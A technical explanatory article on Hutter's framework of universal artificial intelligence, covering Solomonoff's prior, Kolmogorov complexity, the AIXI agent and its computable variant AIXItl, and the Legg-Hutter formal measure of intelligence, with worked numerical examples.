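# Universal Intelligence Measures in Hutter's Framework and What They Say about Advanced Agents

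## Background: predicting an unknown world with short programs (1964 to 2000)

A universal intelligence measure is a mathematical score of how well an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, performs across every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. The best-known measure grew out of AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI plans over all such environments at once and gives simpler ones more weight. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the mathematics of AIXI to define a numerical measure of any agent's intelligence. Since 2011 researchers have also used the framework to prove results about agents that could falsify their rewards, rewrite their own goals or meet copies of themselves.

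Hutter took the idea of an agent and an environment that exchange signals from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning from reward. To handle an environment the agent knows nothing about in advance, he used a theory of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

### An agent, an environment and two coins

In each turn, the agent picks an action from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses whether they will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent,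 and the coins together with whoever pays out are the environment. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is 1 or 0 dollars.

A history is the full record of actions and percepts so far, for instance "guessed 1, saw one head, won 1; guessed 1, saw two heads, won 0". A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history, or gives each action a probability. In this framework the agent is its policy, whether a neural network or a person with a keyboard carries it out. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept after any history and action. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so the policy "always guess 1" earns 50 cents a round on average and "always guess 2" earns 25. If each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, two heads come up in 64 percent of rounds and one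 head in 32 percent, so guessing 2 is better. A policy that counts heads and changes its guess when the coins look biased does well in both environments.

Legg and Hutter use reward because they cannot assume that every agent understands instructions. Animal trainers use treats for the same reason. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the environment can attach reward to winning a game or solving a puzzle, so the setup covers many tasks. A utility function is more general because it assigns a worth to whole histories. A player could, for example, care about the longest unbroken run of right guesses and ignore the money. Reward is the special case in which the worth comes directly from a number in the percept.

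How good a policy is depends on how one adds up rewards over time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 for ever. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. After 1,000 rounds they are 900 and 936. The usual way to settle such comparisons is discounting: multiply the reward i rounds ahead by γ^i, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value V of a policy in an environment is then the expected discounted total,

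V = (1/Γ) · E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …], with Γ = γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Dividing by Γ keeps the value between 0 and 1 when every reward lies in that range. For fair coins, "always guess 1" has value 0.5 for every γ.

With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten rounds away counts for about 0.42 now, and the same reward a hundred rounds away counts for about 0.004. The horizon, beyond which rewards hardly affect the agent's choice, is roughly 1/(1 − γ) under this kind of discounting, or 20 rounds here. Legg and Hutter object that for any fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. A discount of 1/i² avoids this problem because the agent looks further ahead in proportion to its age. For their own measure, Legg and Hutter drop discounting and admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The coin game could pay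 out forever, so it would qualify only if its prizes shrank, for example from half a dollar for a right guess in the first round to a quarter in the second, and so on.

### How simple is a hypothesis?

A player who knows the coins only needs to do arithmetic. Playing well without knowing them is harder, and the standard tool for it is Bayes' rule. The player lists hypotheses about the environment and gives each a starting weight, called its prior. After each percept, the player multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that percept under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Bayes' rule does not determine which hypotheses to list or what priors to give them.

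Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain why giving every hypothesis equal weight fails, even though it looks neutral. They trace the idea to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every theory consistent with the data. Infinitely many hypotheses cannot all have the same positive weight. Even where equal weights are possible, they depend on how one describes the problem. Take 1,000 draws from an urn of black and white balls. If every count of black balls is equally likely, the prior over the proportion of black is flat. If every sequence of draws is equally likely, almost all the weight is near one half, because far more sequences contain about 500 black balls than contain none.

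People use Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a test-taker must give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formulas 2k and 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 both fit these four numbers, but the first gives 10 as the next number and the second gives 58, which an examiner would mark wrong. Turning this preference into a prior requires a measure of simplicity that applies to any hypothesis, and the theory of computation provides one.

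A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a minimal model of a computer. It has a tape, a head that reads and writes one cell of the tape at a time, and a finite list of rules. According to the widely accepted Church-Turing thesis, such machines can compute whatever a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. Some Turing machines, called universal, can reproduce the output of any other Turing machine when given a description of that machine followed by its input. The input to a universal machine is therefore a program in the ordinary sense.

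The theory works best when programs are prefix programs, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. The machine can then tell where a program ends without an end marker. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set. These sets are useful because of Kraft's inequality, which Bédard (2025) proves in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. If every program of length l receives the weight 2^(−l), the weights add up to at most 1. Each program corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. The interval has length 2^(−l), and no two intervals overlap, because no program begins another. The four strings above have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

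The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine U, the reference machine, print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Solomonoff (1964), Andrey Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1966) arrived at the idea independently. Leonid Levin and Chaitin added the prefix version in the 1970s.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a few lines of code can print it with a loop. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a trillion bits, which we can prove by counting. There are 2^n strings of length n, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has enough of a pattern for a program to save more than ten bits.

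By the invariance theorem, K depends on the reference machine only up to a constant. Suppose that a program q of 10,000 bits lets machine U′ imitate machine U. Then q followed by any program for U is a program for U′ with the same output. So no string, however long, can be more than 10,000 bits more complex on U′ than on U. A program that lets U imitate U′ gives a bound in the other direction. Bédard points out a small exception for universal machines that require their inputs in a wasteful code, such as tally marks.

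The constant is negligible for a billion-bit string but dominates the complexity of a twenty-bit string. Any string, however intricate, even has complexity 1 on a universal machine built with that string wired in. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a philosophical nuisance and ask for a "natural" reference machine, one for which some agreed machine has a short translator. They concede that nobody has settled which machine that should be, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. The choice of reference machine can do far more damage when an agent acts on its predictions.

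A second limitation is that no program can compute K. If one could, a slightly longer program could compute K for each string in order and print the first whose K exceeds one million. If the K-calculator and the search take 10,000 bits together, and writing the number one million takes about 40 more, then a program of about 10,040 bits would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This contradiction is a formal version of Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described in twenty syllables" describes that number in fewer than twenty.

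K is still computable in the limit (Catt and Hutter, 2020, *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*). One can run all programs side by side and record the shortest that has printed x so far. Its length eventually reaches K(x), but in general one cannot tell when, because a shorter program may still be running and no general method can determine whether it will halt. Mathematical proof does not solve this problem. Chaitin showed that any consistent system of axioms has a threshold, roughly the complexity of the system itself, and cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it.

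### Solomonoff's prior

Imagine a universal machine whose program comes from coin flips, one bit at a time as the machine asks for them. The chance that the flips spell out a given program p is 2^(−length(p)), so every extra bit halves it. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output of such a machine begins with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

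A program is minimal here if cutting off its last bit would stop it from producing x. Without some such restriction, the sum is infinite, as Solomonoff's original sum was. If a program prints x and ignores whatever follows it, there are two padded versions one bit longer, four that are two bits longer, and so on, and the versions of each length together add as much weight as the original program. Bédard describes how prefix programs later solved the same problem in the sum over programs that print x and halt.

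The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x). Suppose only two programs reproduce the data so far, one of 5 bits and one of 10. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/1,024, a ratio of 32 to 1, so the short program has 32/33 of the total weight, about 97 percent. If the short program prints 1 next and the long one prints 0, the predicted probability of a 1 is about 97 percent. If the next bit is 0, the short program is ruled out and the long one has all the remaining weight. As long as both programs fit the data, the ratio stays at 32 to 1, because both are deterministic and reproduce the data equally well.

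Hypotheses that involve chance lose weight gradually. In the coin game, compare "fair coins" with "coins that land heads 80 percent of the time", and suppose the second takes five more bits to write down. The odds then start at 32 to 1 for fair coins. A round with two heads has probability 0.25 under the first hypothesis and 0.64 under the second, so each such round multiplies the odds for bias by 2.56. After four in a row the odds for bias have grown by a factor of about 43, which is more than the initial 32. The two hypotheses together now give two heads a probability of about 47 percent in the next round and one head about 40 percent. The player should therefore switch from guessing 1 to guessing 2, although 1 was still the better guess after three such rounds.

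This second calculation uses a different form of the prior. Instead of summing over programs that print definite strings, one can average over probabilistic hypotheses ν, each with the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν:

ξ(x) = sum of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) over all hypotheses ν

The weights are the universal prior and the average is the universal mixture. The mixture and M agree up to a constant factor. Rathmanner and Hutter find this striking, since M starts from something close to Epicurus's indifference. If all programs of some great length ℓ are equally likely, and a program needs only m bits, the remaining ℓ − m bits can be filled in 2^(ℓ−m) ways without changing its output, so it gets a share of 2^(−m). The preference for simplicity therefore follows from counting programs, which Rathmanner and Hutter take as a justification of Occam's razor.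 A sceptic can reply that the justification depends on the reference machine, because which programs are short depends on the machine.

Some hypotheses in the mixture are not quite probability distributions, because a program may print x and then run forever without printing anything more. Its weight counts towards M(x), but towards neither M(x0) nor M(x1). Suppose that after x, programs with total weight 1/4 print a 1, programs with weight 1/8 print a 0, and programs with weight 1/8 print nothing more. Then M(x) is 1/2, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is 1/2, the probability that it is 0 is 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 is not assigned to either symbol. A semimeasure is a probability assignment whose total may be less than one in this way. For pure prediction, the gap is a technicality that rescaling can remove, but for an agent, some authors have interpreted the missing probability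 as the chance of death.

M is also lower semicomputable, which means that a program can produce rising estimates that get arbitrarily close to M(x), though there is no way to tell from them how close they are. The program runs all programs side by side and adds 2^(−length(p)) to its estimate whenever it finds another minimal program p that prints x. Hutter's universal mixture ranges over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, a class that includes every computable probability distribution and the mixture itself.

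### How fast the predictions improve

Solomonoff published the theorem that justifies the method in 1978, fourteen years after the method itself. Let the data come from a source μ, which may be random, provided that a program can compute its probabilities. At each step compare the probabilities that M gives to the possible next symbols with the true ones, and square the differences. In the form that Rathmanner and Hutter give, the expected total of these squares, over an infinite future, satisfies

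total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 + a constant

The proof uses the fact that the mixture M contains μ as one of its terms, with weight 2^(−K(μ)). Up to a constant factor, M(x) is therefore at least 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every x, so the natural logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is at most K(μ) · ln 2 plus a constant, however long x is. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each step, and the expected value of each term is at least the expected squared error at that step. The expected squared errors therefore have a finite sum, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

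For a source described by a 1,000-bit program, the total expected squared error is at most about 693, ignoring the constant. The expected number of steps at which the squared error exceeds 0.01 is therefore at most about 69,300, though the theorem does not determine when those steps occur. For a source without randomness, Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the number of mistakes is at most about 1.4 times the length of any program that generates the sequence. A 1,000-bit program thus allows at most about 1,400 wrong guesses, however long the sequence. Hutter (1999), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, bounds the difference between the expected number of mistakes and the number made by a forecaster who knows the true source.

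These totals can make the method look slower to learn than it is. If a sequence endlessly repeats one image whose complexity is a million bits, the bound allows close to a million errors, yet anyone who has seen the image once can predict the rest. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) refines the result by bounding the errors still to come in terms of the complexity of the source given the data already seen. After one showing of the image, that complexity is tiny. The refined bound does not assume that nature is uniform, because the complexity stays large if the future is nothing like the past.

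The method can also confirm universal claims such as "all ravens are black", which earlier systems of inductive logic could not do. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession says that after s successes in n trials, the chance of another success is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the first thousand ravens in a population of a million are all black, this rule puts the probability that every raven is black at about 0.1 percent. For an infinite population, the probability stays at zero however many black ravens are seen. The universal prior gives positive weight to the proportion of black ravens being exactly 1, since 1 is a simple number, so the probability that no non-black raven will turn up approaches 1 if none does. The probability of a counterexample after n black ravens is roughly 2^(−K(n)). Oddly, this makes a counterexample more likely after exactly 1,000,000 ravens than after 982,093, because the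 round number has the shorter description. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this as sensible caution about simple numbers, and add that people rarely know their exact count. The defence is not very convincing, but the effect is tiny.

The bound assumes little about the world. The observations can depend on one another, and their pattern may change over time. The source must have computable probabilities, but this condition can be partly relaxed. For a coin whose bias is an incomputable number, M still does nearly as well as any computable method, although the total error may grow slowly without limit. The main drawback is that no computer can evaluate M exactly. Better engineering will not change this, because every computable predictor fails in some computable environment. Such an environment runs the predictor, finds which bit it favours, and outputs the other one, so the predictor is wrong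 at every step. A method that succeeds on all computable sources must therefore be incomputable.

Solomonoff regarded the theory as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate, much as searching the complete game tree defines perfect chess even though nobody can do it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, takes a similar view of large language models. It describes training them to predict text as a bounded approximation to universal compression that improves with scale, but acknowledges that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

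Good predictions already support some decisions. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a patient with a 10 percent chance of cancer, and assign a loss of 1 to a missed cancer and 0.01 to needless treatment. Acting on the more likely diagnosis, no cancer, has an expected loss of 0.1, while treating the patient has an expected loss of 0.009. Over any number of such decisions, a forecaster who uses M to minimize expected loss will lose only a little more than one who knows the true probabilities.

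That guarantee holds only when the decisions don't affect the observations, as in the coin game. The coins fall the same way whatever the player guesses, so each round is evidence about all three guesses. If the guesses did influence the coins, a player who had always guessed 1 would have no data on what follows a guess of 2. Solomonoff's bound wouldn't help, because it covers only the history that actually occurred. To choose well, the player would have to compare possible futures, only one of which will happen, and consider whether a losing guess now could provide information that more than makes up for the loss later.

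## AIXI, the ideal agent for an unknown computable world (2000 to 2005)

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000) gave a rule for comparing such futures. Decision theory already covered agents that know the probabilities of their environment, and Solomonoff had shown how to predict without knowing them. Hutter combined the two by replacing the true probabilities in decision theory with a universal mixture. He first called the resulting agent AIξ, after the Greek letter xi that stands for the mixture, and later AIXI.

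An agent that knows its environment can find the best policy by working backwards. At the last step, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. At the step before, it considers each action and adds each possible reward to the value of the best last action in the situation that would follow. It averages these totals over the possible percepts, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the action with the highest average. It repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the present. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax because it alternates between expectations and maxima.

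Looking ahead matters because rewards often arrive late. Hutter's example is a series of chess games in which each step is one move and the only reward is 1 for a win. An agent that maximised just its next reward would play terribly, and would still play badly if the reward also reflected the number of pieces on the board.

### The formula

AIXI does the same for an environment it does not know. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. Let a stand for an action, e for a percept, r for the reward in that percept, m for the last step of the agent's life and U for the reference machine. At step k, AIXI takes the action

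aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{eₖ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ} 2^(−length(q))

where "argmax" means the action that gives the largest total. The expression is easiest to read from the inside out.

The innermost sum, at the far right, runs over programs q. Each program is a candidate for the environment. It reads the actions a₁ to aₘ and prints the percepts e₁ to eₘ, always printing a percept before it reads the next action. AIXI eliminates any program that would not have printed the first k − 1 percepts in response to the first k − 1 actions, and it learns only through this elimination. Each remaining program has the weight 2^(−length(q)), and their sum measures how likely one particular future is under the universal mixture. The weights no longer add up to one after the elimination, but rescaling them would multiply the totals for all actions by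 the same number and leave the choice unchanged. The programs are deterministic, but AIXI can still handle noisy environments because a noisy environment is a weighted collection of deterministic ones.

The bracket adds up the rewards in that future, and the alternating sums and maxima form an expectimax calculation. The agent chooses its next action after seeing the current percept, so the maximum over aₖ₊₁ is inside the sum over eₖ, and the chosen action can differ for each percept. With two actions and two possible percepts, a ten-step plan has about a million branches, and AIXI considers infinitely many programs for each one.

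Most reinforcement learning methods rely on situations recurring. AIXI treats the entire history as its situation, so no situation ever recurs, and experience carries over only through the programs that are still consistent with that history. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) notes that useful knowledge can therefore arrive in any format, such as a manual in the first few percepts, as long as a short program can interpret it.

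### Exploration follows from planning

Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen. In world A, the action "left" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "right" gives 0. In world B, "left" also gives 0.5, but "right" gives 1. The program for B is one bit longer, so A has two thirds of the total weight and B has one third.

If the agent has only one step, it should go left, which gives a reward of 0.5, while right gives 1/3 on average. Over two steps, going left twice gives a total of 1. If the agent goes right first, then with probability 1/3 it receives 1, learns that it is in world B, and goes right again for a total of 2. With probability 2/3 it receives nothing, learns that it is in world A, and goes left for a total of 0.5. The average is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, so the two plans are equally good. Over three steps, trying right first gives 5/3 on average, while always going left gives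 3/2.

Over m steps, "always left" earns 0.5m. "Try right first, then adapt" earns

2/3 · 0.5(m − 1) + 1/3 · m = 2m/3 − 1/3

which is larger once m exceeds 2. Over ten steps the totals are 5 and about 6.3. The formula contains no bonus for curiosity. Trying right pays because the plan for later steps can depend on what the agent finds out.

The same calculation shows when AIXI will not explore. If the program for world B is n bits longer than the program for A, trying right is worthwhile only when m exceeds 2^n. Ten extra bits require more than 1,024 remaining steps, and twenty require more than a million. Under discounting by γ^i, the horizon 1/(1 − γ) replaces m. An agent with γ at 0.95, whose horizon is 20 steps, tries right only if B is at most four bits longer. Otherwise it goes left forever, and since going left gives the same reward in both worlds, no percept changes the weights. This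 policy is the best one under the agent's own prior, but in world B it forgoes half of the available reward.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on its lifespan m, which the formula leaves open. Letting m go to infinity can be disastrous, as Hutter shows with an agent that may take l days off after every √l consecutive days of work and gets a reward of 1 for each day off but none for working. An agent that lives 110 days does best to work for the first 10 and rest for the other 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would earn only about 73. The longer the agent lives, the longer it pays to keep working first, so an immortal agent never stops working and earns nothing, even if it knows the rule from the start.

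Discounting avoids this trap but favours some time scale. Hutter preferred to multiply the reward at step i by 2^(−K(i)), which makes the horizon grow faster than any computable function of the agent's age. He also considered a horizon proportional to age, noting that people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead. He was unsure whether the choice of horizon was a detail or a central problem.

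### What Hutter proved about AIXI

Solomonoff's convergence theorem also applies to AIXI's predictions, but only for the actions AIXI takes. An agent that always goes left, for instance, may never learn what reward it would get by going right.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example showing that performance guarantees for an acting agent must be weaker than those for pure prediction. There are two possible environments, and in each the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The environments differ only in which action leads where. Every policy earns nothing in one of them, so no policy can do nearly as well as possible in every computable environment.

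The other example resembles guessing a password. Exactly one action out of a huge number gives a reward, and it has no description shorter than itself. If the password has 20 bits, any given policy will need about a million attempts for some passwords. Predicting a sequence generated by a 20-bit program involves at most about 28 mistakes. The worst-case number of errors therefore grows like 2^K in acting, compared with K in prediction. Hutter answers that the relevant complexity is that of the environment given the history so far, which can be tiny if the agent has received a hint.

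Hutter's 2005 book therefore relies on weaker kinds of optimality, which he had proved in 2002. One is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves this in a few lines. A policy's value under the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments, and AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest average. Because every environment has a positive weight, a rival that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher average than AIXI, which contradicts the definition.

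Pareto optimality excludes very little. In the two-world example, "always left" is Pareto optimal too, since any policy that tries right even once does worse in world A. Hutter presents the property as a necessary condition for an ideal agent. He also proved that AIXI has a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, which means that switching from AIXI to any other policy loses at least as much weighted value in some environments as it gains in others. Over ten steps, switching from "try right first" to "always left" gains 0.5 in world A and loses 5 in world B, or 1/3 and 5/3 after weighting. Balanced Pareto optimality therefore excludes "always left", but it restates that AIXI maximises the weighted average, so whether it is a good reason to prefer AIXI depends entirely on whether one accepts the weights.

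The more substantial theorem is about learning. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its average reward per step approaches the best possible as its lifetime grows. Hutter proved that if any self-optimising policy exists for a class, then an agent that plans with a mixture over that class is also self-optimising.

The argument compares shortfalls. A policy's shortfall in an environment is the best possible value there minus the value the policy achieves. The mixture agent maximises the weighted average value, so its average shortfall is no larger than that of the self-optimising rival, whose average shortfall per step goes to zero. The true environment μ has weight w and adds w times its shortfall to the mixture agent's average, and no environment adds a negative amount. The mixture agent's shortfall in μ is therefore at most 1/w times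 the rival's average, so it also goes to zero per step. The factor 1/w can be large, though. With weights of 2^(−K), it is about a million for an environment of 20 bits.

Hutter's main example of a suitable class is ergodic Markov decision processes. In these, the next percept depends only on the current percept and action, and some policy visits every state again and again, so the agent can recover from any mistake. One self-optimising policy acts at random for the first m^(2/3) steps, estimates how the environment responds, and then follows the best plan for that estimate. In a life of a million steps, it explores for 10,000 steps, or one percent of the time, and its estimates are off by about one percent, apart from constants that depend on the environment. The discounted version of the theorem requires the agent's horizon to grow without limit, which happens with a discount of 1/i² but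 not with the usual γ^i.

AIXI doesn't meet the theorem's condition. Its class contains all computable environments, including the heaven-and-hell pair, so no policy is self-optimising for that class. The theorem applies to variants of AIXI that plan with a mixture over a smaller class. Hutter accordingly wrote in 2012 that "a variant is self-optimizing".

Hutter expected that in every environment of practical relevance, the share of wrong decisions made by AIXI itself would shrink to zero. This is stronger than Pareto optimality, and he labelled it a claim, not a theorem. The criterion judges each decision given the history so far, so choosing hell counts as a single error. In 2011, Tor Lattimore and Hutter studied a similar property for all computable environments, namely whether a policy's value eventually stays close to the best still achievable. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI*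 (2026), they showed that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee this for margins below 1/4. The agent proposed in that paper avoids this limitation by taking a random action with a fixed small probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that results from 2015 showed AIXI may never learn to act well if its prior is badly chosen.

### An order of intelligence

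Hutter opened his 2000 paper with a scale that runs from crystals through viruses, bacteria and apes to humans, and he looked for a mathematical relation that would rank all systems in a similar way. He defined a policy p as at least as intelligent as a policy p′, written p ⪰ p′, if

V_ξ(p, h) ≥ V_ξ(p′, h) for every history h

Here V_ξ(p, h) is p's expected reward under the universal mixture if p takes over after history h. The definition includes histories that p would never have produced.

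The order is only partial. Before any experience of the two worlds, "always left" has a higher value than "always right" (0.5 per step compared with 1/3). After a history in which right has just given a reward of 1, the ranking reverses, so neither policy counts as more intelligent. AIXI ranks at least as high as every policy after every history, but only because Hutter defined both the agent and the order using the same mixture. He acknowledged that this leaves open the main question of whether ⪰ is a reliable order of intelligence. If it is, AIXI's universal optimality follows. He firmly believed it was, but he had no proof.

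Legg and Hutter's later score uses the same expected value but measures it only before the agent has any history. Each agent therefore receives a single number, and any two agents can be compared. AIXI still ranks first, so Genewein and colleagues describe it as the upper bound of the score by definition.

### Why no program can compute AIXI

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves by contradiction that AIXI is incomputable. If some program computed AIXI's actions, a second program could use it to build a hostile environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever after the agent first does anything else. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. While AIXI acts in it, every reward is 0 and AIXI's predictions converge to the truth, so the value it expects from its own policy eventually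 falls below w. But the value it expects from deviating is at least w, because the hostile environment alone contributes that much. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the first program computes its actions. Because AIXI is incomputable, it is not one of the computable processes that it considers as possible parts of its world.

Hutter had said that AIXI's actions, like K, are at least computable in the limit. Leike and Hutter corrected this claim for agents that discount an infinite future, identifying two obstacles. First, if two actions have exactly the same value, like the two plans in the two-step game, a program that approximates both values may switch between them forever. Second, Hutter's original definition of value counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing percepts, and no finite computation can confirm that it never stops.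 Leike and Hutter removed the first obstacle by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, and the second by defining value recursively, one step at a time. The resulting agent is computable in the limit, which they consider the minimum requirement for an ideal meant to guide practice.

AIXI's definition ignores computing time. Hutter illustrates this with a message encrypted with a public key. AIXI can easily recover the message because a short program can find the key's prime factors by trying every possibility, even though it might take longer than the age of the universe to run. Hutter regarded this separation of the data an agent needs from the computing time it needs as one of the main insights behind the theory.

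### AIXItl, a version with limits on time and length

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, assumes, as most AI research does, that some program can act intelligently on an ordinary computer. If that program is l bits long and runs for t operations per step, one could run all of the about 2^l programs of that length and follow the best. Hutter compares this to monkeys at typewriters, one of whom eventually produces Shakespeare. The hard part is recognising the best program, because a program's expected reward under the universal mixture is incomputable.

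A simpler approach is to put the limits on the programs that model the environment and to plan with expectimax as before. Hutter works this out and rejects it. In chess, the resulting agent would be guaranteed to beat only players that search every line of play by brute force, and such players play poorly in any reasonable amount of time.

Instead, AIXItl requires each program to output an estimate of its own future reward along with its action. It admits a program only if there is a formal proof that this estimate never exceeds the program's true expected reward under the mixture. Such programs exist because the best achievable value, like M, can be approximated from below. A program can run that approximation for a fixed time and report the value it reaches. The agent then works as follows.

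1. Write out all strings of a chosen length P, check which of them are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its reward, and keep those programs.
2. Discard every program longer than l.
3. Run each remaining program on the current history for at most t operations. If it has not finished by then, set its estimate to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

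The proofs need to be checked only once, which takes time of the order of P² · 2^P. Each step after that takes time of about t · 2^l. Even if programs were limited to 100 bits, the size of about 12 characters of text, and a million operations each, a machine that performs 10^18 operations a second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action. The proof search would normally take much longer, since a proof about a program is usually longer than the program.

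Hutter proved that at every step AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a proof of length P. He concluded that if a computable solution to the problem of AI exists, then AIXItl is one, apart from the enormous constant factor. The theorem does not fully support this conclusion, because it compares provable estimates, not actual rewards. A program that acts very well has no influence if it cannot justify its actions with a high estimate or if its proof is too long. Programs also have to continue plans that other programs began. Hutter expected this to do little harm when tasks come in separate episodes, but he listed it as an open problem.

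In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter used a similar search to speed up any given program, by looking for proofs that a faster one computes the same function. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) removes the limit on program length by using programming languages in which every program finishes. Approximations that people have run, such as MC-AIXI, drop the proof search and consider a much smaller class of environments.

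## The Legg-Hutter definition of intelligence (2005 to 2007)

Hutter derived his order of intelligence from the equations for AIXI, so it might not match what people mean by intelligence. From 2005, he and Shane Legg instead started with definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had proposed, reduced them to one sentence, and turned that sentence into a formula. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) introduced the idea in two pages. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) expanded it to eight, and the 2007 article gave the full argument.

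### From expert opinion to one sentence

Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, equated intelligence with judgement and the ability to adapt to circumstances. The psychologist W. V. Bingham called it the ability to solve new problems. David Wechsler, whose tests are still widely used, defined it as a capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment.

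Legg and Hutter looked for what ten such definitions had in common. Each describes an individual dealing with something outside itself, which Legg and Hutter call the environment. Each mentions success or profit, which implies that the individual has a goal. The emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the individual does not fully know the environment beforehand, so it must be able to cope with many possibilities. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

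These ten definitions agree partly because Legg and Hutter grouped them together for taking a similar view. They discuss other definitions separately. Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" leaves abstract thinking to be defined. Defining intelligence as the possession of knowledge would seem to make a library intelligent. A statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, quick learning and other capacities, but Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, because a machine might achieve the same effect with different ones.

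Legg and Hutter also ask whether a young child, who learns fast but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. An agent may solve a hard problem at once through experience alone, or eventually just by trying a vast number of answers. They therefore want to measure how quickly an agent adapts.

The measure also had to be absolute. An IQ score rates a person relative to a population, with the average set at 100. Some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the population of machines changes as technology advances, so a relative score would keep shifting.

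### From the sentence to the formula

The agent is a policy, and reward represents the goal. The definition must also specify which environments to include, what counts as achieving a goal in each one, and how to combine the results.

Legg and Hutter include only environments whose probabilities a program can compute. The set of all probability rules is too large, because most of them have no finite description. No computer could run an environment that followed such a rule, and an agent would find little structure in it to learn. The restriction still allows chance, as in the coin game.

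Legg and Hutter measure achievement by expected total reward, with the total capped at 1 instead of discounted. Each choice of the discount factor γ would give a different definition of intelligence, and they wanted only one. The cap also keeps the sum finite, but it lets the timing of rewards vary between environments. One version of a game might offer 2^(−k) for a right move in cycle k, so that half of the total reward is gone after one cycle. Another might offer 0.9^k/9, which takes about seven cycles to offer half. A good agent must cope with both versions, since both are in the class.

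One objection is that nothing guarantees such a cap in the real universe. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the world and not part of physics. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that gives rewards and enforces the limit, but Legg and Hutter build this system into the environment to keep the framework simple.

To combine the results, they weight the environments by the universal prior. The universal intelligence of a policy π is

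Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where E is the set of computable environments with total reward of at most 1, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.

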